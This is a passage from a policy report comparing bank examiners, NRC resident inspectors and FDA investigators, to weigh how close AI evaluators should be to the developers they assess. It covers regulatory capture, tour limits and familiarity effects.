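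This is consistent with the results on closures. The examiners in OCC and FDIC field offices lived near the banks but worked for national agencies, while the state examiners worked for a state that had its own interest in local lending. Together, the studies suggest that stationing evaluators near a firm may be safer if their employer has no stake in how well the firm does.

A study of investment advisers also separates the effect of distance from the effect of which regulator is in charge. After a 2010 law moved mid-sized US advisers from federal to state oversight, the probability of client complaints rose by 25–50%, according to Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar's abstract for the same American Finance Association session. The increase was largest among advisers further from their regulators and among those in financially weak states. The move seems to have weakened oversight, but less so where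 the regulator was nearby.

In late 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of 130 of the European Union's most important banks from national authorities. Lim and colleagues cite two studies in which these banks then reduced their lending or their leverage compared with banks that stayed under national supervision. Moving supervision to a central authority therefore seems to have made large banks more cautious, whereas small American banks became less cautious when their supervisors moved away. Lim and colleagues suggest that local knowledge matters less for a big international bank, and that a central supervisor can stop such banks from exploiting differences between countries' rules. The leading AI developers are more like the large banks in this respect, because they operate in many countries and knowledge of a local property market doesn't help in testing their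 models.

*Between capture and discretion* (Ignatowski, Werger and Korte, 2015), an ECB working paper, covers about 780 US banks from 2003 to 2012. It measures their lobbying, their proximity to members of the congressional subcommittee responsible for banks, and whether their directors had worked for regulators or the government, but not their physical distance from supervisors. When a bank's capital falls too low, US law requires some sanctions and lets regulators add others. Banks that had lobbied were 12% less likely to receive the additional sanctions, and the other two kinds of connection had effects of similar size. None of the three kinds of connection prevented a bank's closure once it was in deep trouble.

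Connections therefore seem to have made regulators more lenient when they had discretion, but not when the bank's condition left them little choice. The researchers cannot tell whether the lighter treatment was a mistake. Lobbying works over any distance, so keeping evaluators out of a developer's offices would not protect them from lobbying.

### What examiners learn beyond public data

All these studies infer what examiners know from how banks behave. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the examiners' own ratings, taken from the Federal Reserve's confidential records of 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. Each examination ended in a rating on a five-point scale like the OCC's, with 5 the worst.

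The researchers built a model that predicts the rating from the company's previous rating, its accounts and, for listed companies, market data. The model explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings. They rounded each prediction to a whole grade and subtracted it from the examiner's rating. The difference should reflect what the examiner learned or judged beyond the data in the model.

Ratings differed more from the prediction when examiners were better placed to collect soft information, as would be expected if such information matters. Ratings from examiners more than 50 miles away were on average 0.033 grades closer to the prediction, which is 15% of the average difference. Because ratings come in whole grades, this is equivalent to roughly three ratings in every hundred being one grade closer. Differences were 0.027 grades, or 12%, larger for on-site examinations than for off-site ones.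 Nearly all of this gap came from privately held companies, about which the public knows less. The researchers' conference slides, *Supervision as Information Production* (2026), show that differences were also 20% smaller at listed companies than at private ones.

These effects are small. Most of a rating follows from facts that an analyst in another city could look up, and distance affects only a little of the rest. Visits added most where the least information was public, so they may be useful to AI evaluators, because developers publish little about how they use their most advanced models internally.

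The differences between actual and predicted ratings may also reflect things other than information. A nearby examiner who likes the managers could rate more generously than predicted, and this would count as knowledge in the test of distance, which makes no distinction between generous and harsh departures. Some examiners were also persistently tougher than others. An examiner whose ratings at other companies had been a full grade harsher than predicted tended to be a quarter of a grade harsher at the next.

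Beyhaghi and colleagues answer that the differences predict what companies do next, even after allowing for each examiner's usual strictness. When a rating was one grade tougher than predicted, the company's assets shrank by 5.9% and its capital ratio rose by 0.3–0.4 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a company has to respond to a harsh rating whether or not it deserves one. The results for lenient ratings are stronger evidence. Companies that received them went on to have more bad loans, by 0.1 percentage points against an average of 1.3%. If the examiners had been generous because they knew something good about the company, bad loans should not have risen. Either the examiners missed a problem, or their leniency encouraged the company to take more risk.

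### A nearby office and a desk in the bank

In Lim and colleagues' sample, the average bank was about 96 kilometres from its supervisors' office before the closure. The studies therefore compare examiners an hour's drive away with examiners who had to travel further, not with examiners who had a permanent desk inside the bank. A permanent desk would replace occasional visits with daily contact, which could increase both the benefits and the drawbacks of closeness.

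Field-office examiners could also tell when one bank's practices were unusual, because they inspected several banks and worked alongside colleagues who covered others. Resident teams often lack this advantage, which is why the foreign supervisors who reviewed the OCC in 2013 wanted to move resident examiners into shared offices. The studies of closures fit that advice, since they show the harm from moving supervisors far from a bank, not from moving them out of its building. For AI, the closest equivalent would be an evaluators' office in San Francisco that sends people into several developers.

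The examiners could also act on what they learned. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of advanced AI, describes bank supervisors' powers as ranging from sending a letter to withdrawing a bank's licence, and notes that they use the milder powers far more often than the most severe one. A nearby examiner who discovered weak loans could insist on larger reserves or smaller dividends. Much of the measured effect of closeness may depend on this power. An AI evaluator who finds a flaw usually has to persuade the developer to fix it, so the same increase in knowledge could produce a smaller increase in safety.

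Oversight by agreement can also carry serious penalties. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread about them. According to *Who Can Say No?*, the clearing house published its findings and suspended or expelled the banks that failed. Members had accepted these rules by contract, but expulsion was still a serious threat. Most AI evaluators have no comparable sanction.

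## Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US civilian nuclear plants, has stationed inspectors at them since 1978. These resident inspectors live near the plant, work there full time and may stay for years. Congress and the NRC worried from the start that residents would grow too friendly with plant staff, and the NRC has been adjusting its safeguards against this ever since.

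### Why the NRC moved inspectors into the plants

Before 1978, inspectors travelled to the plants from five regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their working time on site, much of it reading records. GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors At Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979) pointed out that this system relied heavily on the accuracy of the plant owner's statements and documents.

In June 1974, federal inspection staff began a two-year trial in which two inspectors moved close to a total of four reactor sites. The staff judged the idea workable, mainly because the inspectors used their time better. A 1977 study compared five arrangements, ranging from the existing regional system to an inspector in the control room 24 hours a day, and recommended full-time inspectors at the plants. GAO noted that the study used "very subjective criteria".

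The NRC wanted the resident inspector programme to help it learn more about conditions at the plants, check the owners' performance independently, and respond better to incidents, according to *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), a paper by its most senior staff official. The NRC sent out the first 20 residents in 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island the following year put it under pressure to expand the programme quickly, and GAO warned against filling the posts with people who lacked the training.

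### What residents do and publish

The NRC places at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. *Benchmarking*, the NRC's recent comparison with other agencies, counts 119 residents at 57 locations, about 4% of the NRC's staff. The NRC says residents visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask workers whether they have safety concerns. Workers can also bring them allegations. According to GAO's 1979 report, residents could go anywhere in the plant without an escort and lived close enough to arrive within minutes if an accident happened at night.

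Unlike US bank regulators, the NRC publishes its inspection reports, so outsiders can read what the inspectors found. A member of the public complained that one report described a check of an emergency diesel generator but listed no documents to support it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, confirmed that the inspectors had done the work but found that inspectors across the country gave inconsistent amounts of supporting detail. The NRC has since trained inspectors on what to list and plans to clarify the rule.

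A published report also leaves out whatever a supervisor has removed. Residents brief their supervisors before they present findings to the plant, and managers oversee decisions about how serious a finding is and whether to penalise the owner. In another complaint, someone alleged that a supervisor had suppressed inspectors' findings of apparent violations. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) did not substantiate this, and found that the supervisor had sometimes come to agree with an inspector. However, the NRC had issued one of the disputed violations as only an "observation", and the plant had still not resolved it when the investigation ended. The Inspector General saw no safety concern in that issue. Still, the NRC can put a softened finding in a milder category, much as the OCC can turn one into an informal recommendation.

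### Limits on friendship

Residents often live in small towns where the plant's employees may be the only people with a similar background. Under the code of conduct that GAO described in 1979, a resident had to be careful about whom his family socialised with, which clubs his wife joined and who his children's best friends were. The NRC would not let residents receive official mail at the plant, in case the owner tampered with it, so some spent six to eight hours a week collecting it from a post office.

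Other NRC rules, reprinted in GAO's 1983 report on residents, barred inspectors from going out to eat or attending entertainment with plant staff, even if they paid for themselves. They could accept a TV dinner at the plant during an inspection, and could generally keep existing friendships that did not create a conflict of interest. By 2022 the NRC described its rules more mildly, saying that it discouraged residents from joining social activities involving plant employees and required them to tell their managers about any existing relationships with plant staff or contractors.

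GAO expected the restrictions to make recruitment harder but thought them necessary. It also warned that a resident who stays long enough may come to feel part of the plant and defend it against outsiders, whose questions seem to reflect on the resident's own work. A ban on shared dinners would not remove this risk. An AI evaluator who approved a developer's safeguards last year could have the same reason to play down a flaw that existed at the time, even with no friends at the company.

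Inspectors who live far from a plant can also become too friendly with the utility's staff. In the early 1980s, the NRC found that an inspector from a regional office had compromised his objectivity by accepting free tickets from a utility employee. It suspended him for 30 days without pay and barred him from inspecting that utility's plant again.

### Other plants, managers and specialists

Most of the other safeguards are in the NRC's Inspection Manual Chapter 0102, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, last revised in March 2025. The chapter defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards a plant's owner and staff.

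Residents must spend at least one week a year inspecting another plant. One resident told GAO in 1983 that inspectors have no precise standard for cleanliness, for example, and that seeing other plants helped them answer the question "how clean is clean?" The foreign supervisors who reviewed the OCC were similarly concerned about examiners who knew only one bank. A week is short, however, and the NRC does not always meet the requirement. Its measure of objectivity through "diverse experience" was rated red, the worst rating, for 2025. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, attributes this to the government shutdown late in the year and expects the measure to recover in 2026.

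Managers at the regional office should talk to their residents several times a week. They must watch each inspector at work at least once a year if practicable, and must include a written assessment of the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review. Among other things, they consider whether the inspector independently verifies the owner's information and whether the facts support the findings. More senior managers should visit every plant at least once every two years.

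During these visits, managers also ask the plant's executives for feedback on the NRC's work. This can expose an inspector who is unfair or badly informed, but it could also make inspectors reluctant to annoy executives who talk to their managers. An AI institute that asked developers to comment on its evaluators would run the same risk.

The older criteria in GAO's 1983 report had a more basic flaw, because they counted an inspector as more objective for supporting managers' final decisions and generally agreeing with them about how significant an event was. Carmen Segarra, who refused to change her finding about Goldman Sachs, would have rated poorly under those criteria. Under the current chapter, inspectors should still avoid personal interpretations of NRC policy, but managers should consider differences of opinion that have technical merit.

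Regional specialists provide a further check by visiting many plants to inspect areas such as fire protection and security. They can compare plants and may notice things a resident has grown used to. GAO insisted in 1979 that residents should add to these visits rather than replace them.

The NRC is now reducing the role of specialist inspectors. In 2026 its commissioners approved a revised inspection programme which, together with earlier reforms, cuts direct inspection hours by about 40%, according to *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* by NEI, the industry's trade association. One engineering team inspection will take place every three years instead of annually, and residents will take over some areas that specialists now inspect, under the NRC's instructions to its staff. The plan assumes that every operating reactor will keep at least two residents, according to the law firm Morgan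 Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC will therefore depend more on the inspectors closest to the plant and have fewer outsiders to check their judgement.

### How long a resident may stay

The NRC has changed its tour limit, the longest time a resident may spend at one plant, five times.

| Year | Tour limit | Main reason |
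|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Keeping residents objective |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover and expensive moves |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Fear of losing experienced residents |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look at each plant |
| 1997 | 7 years, phased in | Saving money on relocation |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts |

The rule caused the most trouble in the early 1980s, when the first residents were approaching their limit. Mortgage rates were high, and federal allowances did not cover the full cost of moving. The NRC estimated that an average resident would lose about $7,700 by relocating, and it had not yet forced anyone to move because it feared resignations. It asked Congress for permission to pay more, but Congress refused. The change would have raised the NRC's annual relocation costs from about $600,000 to between $880,000 and $1.4 million, an increase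 equal to 2% to 7% of the resident programme's 1982 cost.

In November 1983, GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* recommended that the NRC encourage residents to move but not require it. Residents told GAO that they needed one to two years to get to know a plant thoroughly. Some said that after a couple of years, isolated faults they had noticed early on began to form patterns that led them to deeper problems. Under a five-year limit, an inspector who takes two years to learn a plant spends at least 40% of the tour learning it.

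GAO also worried that forced moves would make inspectors quit. In about 1980, the annual loss rate among the NRC's reactor operations inspectors rose from 3.5% to 17%. Most of those who left were regional inspectors whom the NRC had told to become residents, or who expected to be told next. Like the thrift supervisors who would not follow their office from Little Rock to Dallas, they quit rather than move. Their replacements needed 18 to 24 months of training.

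GAO's evidence on objectivity was weaker. Canada's regulator had kept two residents at each plant for about 20 years without making them move, and said it knew of no potential case of lost objectivity. But the regulator was judging its own staff and may not have looked hard for such cases. The residents GAO interviewed were not a random sample, and they had a personal interest in staying where they were. As alternatives to forced moves, GAO suggested more visits by supervisors, a new supervisor every three years, and temporary postings of about two weeks at other plants. AI institutes could also change supervisors regularly at little cost, which would bring in a fresh perspective without losing the evaluator's knowledge.

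The NRC accepted the advice and dropped the fixed limit in January 1984. Four years later its managers restored five years as the desired maximum. In 1997 the NRC decided to suspend the five-year rule for two years, which it expected to save $1.75 million, and began to phase in a seven-year limit. Callan wrote that the five-year policy appeared to have helped keep residents objective, but gave no supporting data.

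In 2024 the NRC also made it easier for an inspector to return to the same plant. Someone then complained about an inspector who had been a resident at one plant, worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving its owner, and then become a resident at the neighbouring plant, which belonged to the same company. The Inspector General found that this broke no rule, but that the NRC's manuals contradicted each other, which could make the public doubt the agency's integrity. The NRC responded by removing the strict seven-year limit from Chapter 0102, but kept a seven-year limit with exceptions in another chapter.

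The commissioners raised that limit to ten years in September 2025. Commissioner Hanson supported the change because having to move every seven years made the posts hard to fill (Hanson, 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). NRC staff argued that the other safeguards would reveal any loss of objectivity. The decision also let residents telework full time for up to three years after a tour, to spare them an unnecessary move (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). The commissioners told staff to assess later how the changes had affected recruitment and retention, but did not ask them to assess the effect on objectivity.

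The ten-year limit applies to each plant separately. Chapter 0102 does not limit the number of plants an inspector may be assigned to or the total years the inspector may serve as a resident, as long as the inspector's performance remains acceptable.

Two other US agencies have gone further than the NRC and set no limit on how long an inspector can stay at one site. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which keeps ten resident inspectors at five government nuclear sites, abolished its limit in 2022 because it cared more about keeping the posts filled. Most of the Department of Agriculture's 6,500 food inspectors still move to another post after about four years. The NRC compared itself with other agencies and found that none was concerned about its inspectors' objectivity. That makes the NRC unusually cautious, though the other agencies' inspectors may not have stayed objective.

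### Too few experienced residents

The tour limit may have mattered less than one would think from the argument about it, because many residents left long before they reached it. According to Callan, in November 1997 the average resident had been at their current plant for only 1.4 years and the average senior resident for 2.1 years. These figures count only time served so far, so complete tours were longer, but most residents were well short of five years. Many were probably still learning their plants. The NRC may therefore have had more reason to worry about residents missing flaws (a low *d*) than about familiarity making them less candid (a low *r*).

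The share of resident inspectors who left the programme each year doubled from 11% in 1994 to 22% in 1997. Of the 39 who left in 1997, 17 left the NRC altogether, and only one of those 17 retired. Job advertisements drew almost no applicants from inside the agency, and the NRC often sent trainees to a plant within six months of hiring them. It had already introduced relocation bonuses worth 10–25% of salary.

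Only about half of residents said they received adequate support in their duties, according to an Inspector General survey cited in *Supporting the Nuclear Front Line* (Lochbaum, 2015), a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The Inspector General advised the NRC to set up formal ways of asking residents what they needed. Paperwork had been a problem from the beginning. In the first survey of residents, they reported spending an average of 20–25% of their time on clerical tasks, and a few reported as much as 60%.

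More recent evidence is mixed. In its *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024), the NRC Office of the Inspector General judged that the agency retained staff well but needed to recruit better. The agency took an average of 148 days to hire someone in fiscal year 2023, against a federal standard of 80. In June 2025, during a hiring freeze, the NRC expected about 10.8% of its staff to leave that year, more than in previous years. Seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, although Aird reports that this was an improvement.

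An AI institute could have even more trouble with staffing because it has to compete with developers' salaries. A short tour limit would use up the small pool of qualified evaluators faster, particularly if each developer's systems take a year to learn.

### Whether residents stay objective

There is little good evidence on whether resident inspectors lose their objectivity. In 1979 several NRC officials told GAO that residents were citing plants for fewer violations than expected. One inspector had reported 14 in a year and another only two. One official suspected that residents were losing their objectivity, while another thought they might be passing the violations they found to regional inspectors to report. GAO could not tell who was right, because the NRC had never worked out how many violations a good inspector should find.

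By 1983 the NRC had not found inspectors' objectivity to be a significant problem, but GAO noted that the agency had limited ways to test it. The NRC still relies mostly on managers' opinions. Managers should notice an inspector who openly sides with the company, but a manager who was not there can easily miss a fault that a resident decided not to mention.

The NRC could run a better test with data it already collects. It records when each resident arrived at their current plant, according to its *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024), and it publishes inspection findings. Researchers could combine the two to see whether findings become rarer or milder the longer a resident stays, and whether they jump when a new inspector arrives, as others have done for different kinds of inspector. The same document contains a survey in which departing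 residents can tick "Management Promotes Industry Over Adequate Safety" as a reason for leaving. The answers could show whether residents think the pressure comes from management.

In August 2019, industry representatives met senior NRC managers and asked them to halt experiments on a type of electrical explosion that can start fires in plants. A manager stopped the experiments the same day. The Inspector General found that the meeting had influenced the decision and that the managers had not documented it as NRC policy required. The manager had agreed with the industry's criticism of the test procedures, but the NRC later ran the tests under essentially the same procedures, at an extra cost of about $377,000. Limiting how long resident inspectors stay at one plant would not have prevented this, because the decision was made by a senior manager.

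### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had been leaking through a cracked nozzle, and boric acid in the water had eaten through the steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the pressure inside the reactor.

NRC inspectors knew that boric acid and rust had been clogging the filters of radiation monitors and fouling air coolers in the building around the reactor. A 2004 GAO report on the case found that the inspectors did not recognise how important these signs of leakage and corrosion were or fully pass them on. The NRC also considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

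The NRC's own task force concluded in 2002 that the damage was preventable. It criticised the owner for neglecting safety problems, and the NRC and the industry for not following up similar experience at other plants. It also found that the NRC had failed to put together information it already had. The inquiries described poor understanding and communication more than friendship between inspectors and plant staff. Inspectors were close enough to see the evidence, but they needed specialist knowledge of corrosion, and news from other plants, to understand it.

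The NRC's Inspector General criticised a different decision, made by officials at headquarters rather than by the resident inspectors. In late 2001, NRC staff wanted Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of the year so that its owner, FirstEnergy, could check for cracked nozzles, but they agreed to let it run until February. The Inspector General concluded that they had delayed the shutdown largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of stopping early. The NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion.

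Each of the signs at Davis-Besse could pass for a routine maintenance problem, but together they formed an important pattern. Residents had told GAO in 1983 that recognising such patterns was one of the main benefits of staying at a plant for years. Yet in 2005 the NRC revised Chapter 0102 to emphasise that inspectors should not track or trend minor findings. The current chapter keeps the rule without giving a reason and makes managers responsible for enforcing it.

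## FDA investigators posted abroad and sent back to the same plants

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the medicines and medical devices sold in the United States. Its investigators mostly visit plants for a few days at a time, whereas US meat inspectors work in slaughterhouses every day. The FDA's closest equivalent to resident inspectors is a small group of drug investigators posted to its offices in India and China, usually for two years. Because they are based in the same country as the plants rather than at the plants themselves, they resemble bank examiners in field offices more than the NRC's resident inspectors.

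Investigators in the FDA's foreign offices carried out only about 11% of foreign drug inspections in fiscal year 2019, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022). A US-based cadre that inspects only foreign plants carried out another 18%, and the FDA's general pool of US investigators did most of the rest.

The FDA gives every inspection one of three classifications. "No action" means that the investigator found little or nothing wrong, "voluntary action" leaves the plant to correct its deficiencies, and "official action" means that the deficiencies are serious enough for the FDA to step in. As in bank supervision, the person who visited does not decide the final classification. GAO found in 1998 that FDA reviewers often changed foreign inspections to a less serious classification.

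### What a local posting changes

An investigator who flies in from the United States may need several months to get a visa and arrange the trip. Most trips last three weeks and cover several plants. Eight of the 12 cadre members whom GAO interviewed said they had little freedom to extend a visit, so they worked long days and read documents in their hotels at night. An investigator based in India can arrive at short notice and stay longer if something looks wrong. Former foreign-office staff also valued being able to focus on one country's manufacturers and learn how they met US standards, or why they struggled to.

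Visiting investigators have also depended on the plants they were judging. The FDA generally announced foreign inspections up to 12 weeks ahead, although it rarely announced domestic ones. It usually let the plant supply the translator, and could not check that person's competence or accuracy, so a worker's answer that reflected badly on the plant could reach the investigator through someone the plant had chosen. Until about 2015, the FDA also involved plants in arranging investigators' visas and hotels.

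This dependence is worst for the investigators who live furthest away, and it does not come from friendship. A remote AI evaluator who relies on a developer's staff to run the tests and select the logs has a similar problem.

Investigators who live abroad still face a language barrier. The FDA planned to test whether State Department interpreters would serve investigators in China better than those the plants supplied. In May 2024 it said the trial was unlikely to start before autumn because the agency was prioritizing unannounced inspections.

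A posting also doesn't let an investigator inspect more plants. The FDA expects about 15 inspections a year from someone in a foreign office and 16 to 18 from a cadre member. The agency does gain flexibility from the posting, and perhaps some knowledge of the country's industry.

### Empty posts and inexperienced staff

The FDA has struggled to fill the foreign posts. In June 2024, four of the seven investigator positions in India and seven of the nine in China were vacant, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). That left five investigators in two countries with almost 1,100 plants subject to FDA inspection. In November 2021, only one of six positions in India and four of nine in China were vacant.

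Three staff members left China early because of its pandemic restrictions, and others worried about new lockdowns or arbitrary enforcement of security laws. Selected candidates can wait 9 to 12 months for clearances before a posting of only two years. They must already have experience with foreign inspections, so the FDA has to recruit them from its US staff.

Those staff have been leaving too. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 drug investigators into a general pool of about 230 positions and lost 105 others. By May 2024, about 63% of its investigators had joined within the past five years. More than a third of the general pool lacked the experience to inspect a foreign plant alone, which usually takes two to three years to gain. Training the newcomers also left senior investigators less time for inspections.

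FDA officials named travel as the biggest reason investigators leave. The investigators live far from the plants, and one spent 41 hours in transit to reach a Monday inspection in China. The NRC, by contrast, lost inspectors when it told them to move closer to the plants. Jobs in industry seem to explain fewer of the FDA departures, since 61% of the investigators who left the general pool took other positions in the FDA and only 29% left the agency for reasons other than retirement.

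Layoffs in April 2025 removed dozens of FDA support staff who helped with foreign inspections, although the agency reportedly rehired some people (Outsourced Pharma, 2025). In March 2026 an FDA official said the agency had just over 200 investigators for human and animal drugs and hoped to add about 45 over the next year or so (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official*). These totals do not show how many of the posts in India and China are still empty.

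### Arriving without warning

Between January 2014 and August 2015, the FDA gave drug plants in India no more than one business day's notice of an inspection. It then ended this practice, partly because it had not set proper criteria for judging whether the shorter notice had worked.

A better-designed pilot began in India and China in March 2022. The FDA plans about 250 inspections with at most 72 hours' notice and about 250 with at least eight weeks' notice, to compare their costs and findings. By May 2024 it had started 142 inspections, 110 of them unannounced. Investigators twice arrived to find another country's regulator already at the plant, and once found that the company had gone out of business. According to Eglovitch, the FDA had completed about 62% of the planned inspections by March 2026. The agency will not finish its evaluation until all the phases are over.

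The FDA at first intended to use its foreign-office staff for the pilot's unannounced visits. GAO later reported that the FDA expected its US-based cadre to conduct most of them and had enlarged the cadre to do so. Investigators can therefore surprise a plant without living nearby, but this costs more. For safety, the FDA also sends two people on each of these visits, whereas most foreign inspections used to have one.

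In May 2025, after an executive order from President Trump, the FDA said it would expand unannounced inspections to more foreign plants. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported in *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* that the agency carried out more such inspections in those two countries in fiscal year 2026 than in the year before.

There seems to be no public comparison of what locally posted and visiting investigators find. The FDA could make one, because its records identify the investigators and the outcome of each inspection. It would need to compare similar plants, since it gives many of its most complex and urgent foreign inspections to the cadre. It might also need many years of data, because only five posts were filled in 2024. Until then, the case for foreign postings rests on what they make possible rather than any measured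 improvement in finding problems.

### The same investigator at the same plant

The FDA's inspections of medical-device plants provide better evidence on repeated visits. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) studied 4,767 inspections and 2,863 product recalls between 2000 and 2006. It estimated how the hazard of a recall, roughly the chance that a plant would have one in the next short period, varied with the number of times the same investigator had inspected the plant.

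Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the hazard of a recall was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third. This is an example of a familiarity effect, a change in what an inspector finds or reports after repeated contact with the same firm.

The inspections also became less informative. After a first visit, plants with good results went on to have fewer recalls than plants with bad ones. This difference shrank as the same investigator returned, and estimates in the study's *Online Appendices A and B* imply that one or two more visits erased it. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) reports Ball's suggestion that investigators grow complacent.

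The appendix shows no significant change in how often investigators called for official action on later visits, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of almost a fifth in the odds. If complacency had simply made investigators reluctant to report bad news, they should have called for action less often. They seem to have been about as severe as before but worse at telling which plants would have trouble. This suggests that familiarity reduced *d*, the chance of finding a flaw, more than *r*, the chance of reporting it at full strength.

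An agency that counted only serious findings would have noticed nothing wrong. For the same reason, a study of whether the NRC's resident inspectors report fewer violations over time could miss a familiarity effect unless it also looked at later problems at those plants.

### Other explanations for the extra recalls

The FDA did not assign investigators at random, so the plants that saw the same person again may have been different to begin with, for example because they were already in trouble. The researchers found that neither a plant's recent recalls nor the result of its last inspection predicted how often the same investigator had visited. Plants making devices that needed the FDA's strictest form of approval had more repeat visits, but the main analysis allowed for this.

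The result hardly changed when the researchers compared each investigator's visits only with that investigator's other visits, which suggests it didn't arise because lenient investigators were more likely to return. It also held separately for routine inspections and for those that checked compliance.

Frequent inspection is harder to rule out as an explanation. An investigator can visit a plant for the third time only if the FDA has inspected it at least three times, and the FDA may inspect a plant often because of risks that the data do not capture. One result in the appendix counts against this explanation. In 73% of repeat visits, the investigator had also made the previous inspection, and the rise in recalls came from these consecutive visits. When someone else had inspected the plant in between, an investigator's return was associated with a recall hazard about 40% lower. Those plants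 had also been inspected at least three times, so frequent inspection alone should have raised their hazard too.

Recalls are also an ambiguous measure of quality. A company may recall a product because an investigator who knows the plant well has pushed it to look for defects, so more recalls could be a sign of good inspection. But an investigator who returns after a gap also knows the plant, and those visits had fewer recalls. The plant's staff may also learn what a particular investigator checks and neglect everything else. This would not be the investigator's fault, but changing the investigator would still help.

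The result for returning investigators is based on only 423 inspections, and the 57% figure on 171 third visits, so both could be far from the true values. If the pattern is real, an AI institute could let an evaluator return to a developer after a colleague has assessed it. The institute would keep the first evaluator's knowledge and still get a fresh view.

INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, projects that rotation would prevent 100 recalls a year, or 20%, though nobody had tried it. The projection looks high. About a third of the inspections were repeat visits, mostly second ones, so removing the extra hazard from all of them would prevent roughly a tenth of recalls if recalls were spread evenly across inspections. The larger figure must rest on further assumptions, perhaps including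 the benefit of bringing investigators back after a gap. Rotation would also add travel costs and lose some of the knowledge investigators had built up. Studies of inspectors and auditors in other fields also test whether a new person finds more.

### Differences between investigators

An investigator's habits and training may matter as much as familiarity with the plant. In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson examined 14,162 inspections of 3,753 drug plants by 783 investigators from 1990 to 2003. They asked what made an investigator's visit more likely to end in official action, after allowing for the plant's products, its owner's history and the reason for the inspection. The figures here come from that paper, an earlier draft of *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap* (2011), so their direction is more reliable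 than their exact size.

About 18% of the investigators examined individually had a statistically significant effect on the outcome, and the strictest raised the probability of official action by 44 percentage points compared with the average. The plants they visited could explain some of this variation, but substantial differences between investigators remained when the researchers also controlled for the individual plants that the FDA inspected most often.

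Investigators who had taken a course on sterilisation were about 26 percentage points more likely to reach an official-action result, while those who had taken one on active ingredients were about 33 points less likely. The sterilisation course may have taught investigators to spot dangers they would otherwise have missed, and the active-ingredients course may have taught them which oddities were harmless. Unlike Ball and colleagues, Macher and colleagues did not check what happened at the plants afterwards, so they cannot show that either group was right.

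Recent practice also mattered. An investigator who had made ten inspections in the past year was about 20 points more likely to reach an official-action result than one who had made five. Inspections from the year before that did not have this effect, which the researchers interpret as a sign of forgetting. These results are compatible with the device study, since practice at many plants may improve an investigator's judgement while repeated visits to one plant may weaken it. But Ball and colleagues found no clear link between recalls and experience at other plants, so the evidence that varied practice helps is weaker than the evidence that repeated visits do harm. An evaluator who spends a year inside one AI developer gets a lot of repeated exposure to that developer and very little practice elsewhere.

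Macher and colleagues doubt that capture explains all of the differences between investigators, who had nearly the same financial and career incentives. They suggest that investigators also differ in ability and knowledge. Their data cannot rule out capture in individual cases.

To prevent capture, the FDA tried to vary the investigators it sent to each drug plant. Manufacturers and investigators told researchers that this could discourage plants from improving their processes. Investigators differed so much that a new one might judge a change harshly, while a plant that had changed nothing could point out that the last investigator had approved it. Rotating AI evaluators could similarly encourage a developer to keep an old safeguard because a previous evaluator had accepted it. Common standards and training would reduce this problem, as would a written explanation of why each evaluator accepted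 a safeguard.

The study also provides a little evidence about distance. Official action was more likely at US plants than at foreign ones, which the researchers took to mean that US-based investigators learned less abroad. Foreign plants may instead have complied better, or used their advance notice to tidy up. The FDA opened its first foreign offices only in 2008, so the data cannot show whether local investigators would have done better.

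### When the inspectors stopped coming

In March 2020 the FDA halted most inspections because of the pandemic. It inspected three foreign drug plants between then and October, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the previous two years. *FDA Global Drug Inspections* (Cuddy, Lu and Ridley, 2023) found that foreign inspections in 2022 were still 79% below their 2019 level and domestic ones 35% below, though drug manufacturing and imports had not fallen to match. In September 2024, about 2,000 drug companies still had not had a routine inspection since before the pandemic, according to an Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2024).

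The share of inspections that ended in official action doubled between 2019 and 2021, from 14% for domestic plants and 9% for foreign ones, according to *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023). Plants may have become careless while they were not being inspected, but the FDA was also choosing riskier plants. Those it inspected during the pandemic were almost twice as likely to have a history of problems as those it did not.

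The rising share of FDA inspections that end in official action can be misleading, because the number of such inspections fell. According to GAO, 30% of 365 inspections ended in official action in fiscal year 2021, compared with 13% of 1,671 in 2019. That is a drop from about 217 to about 110.

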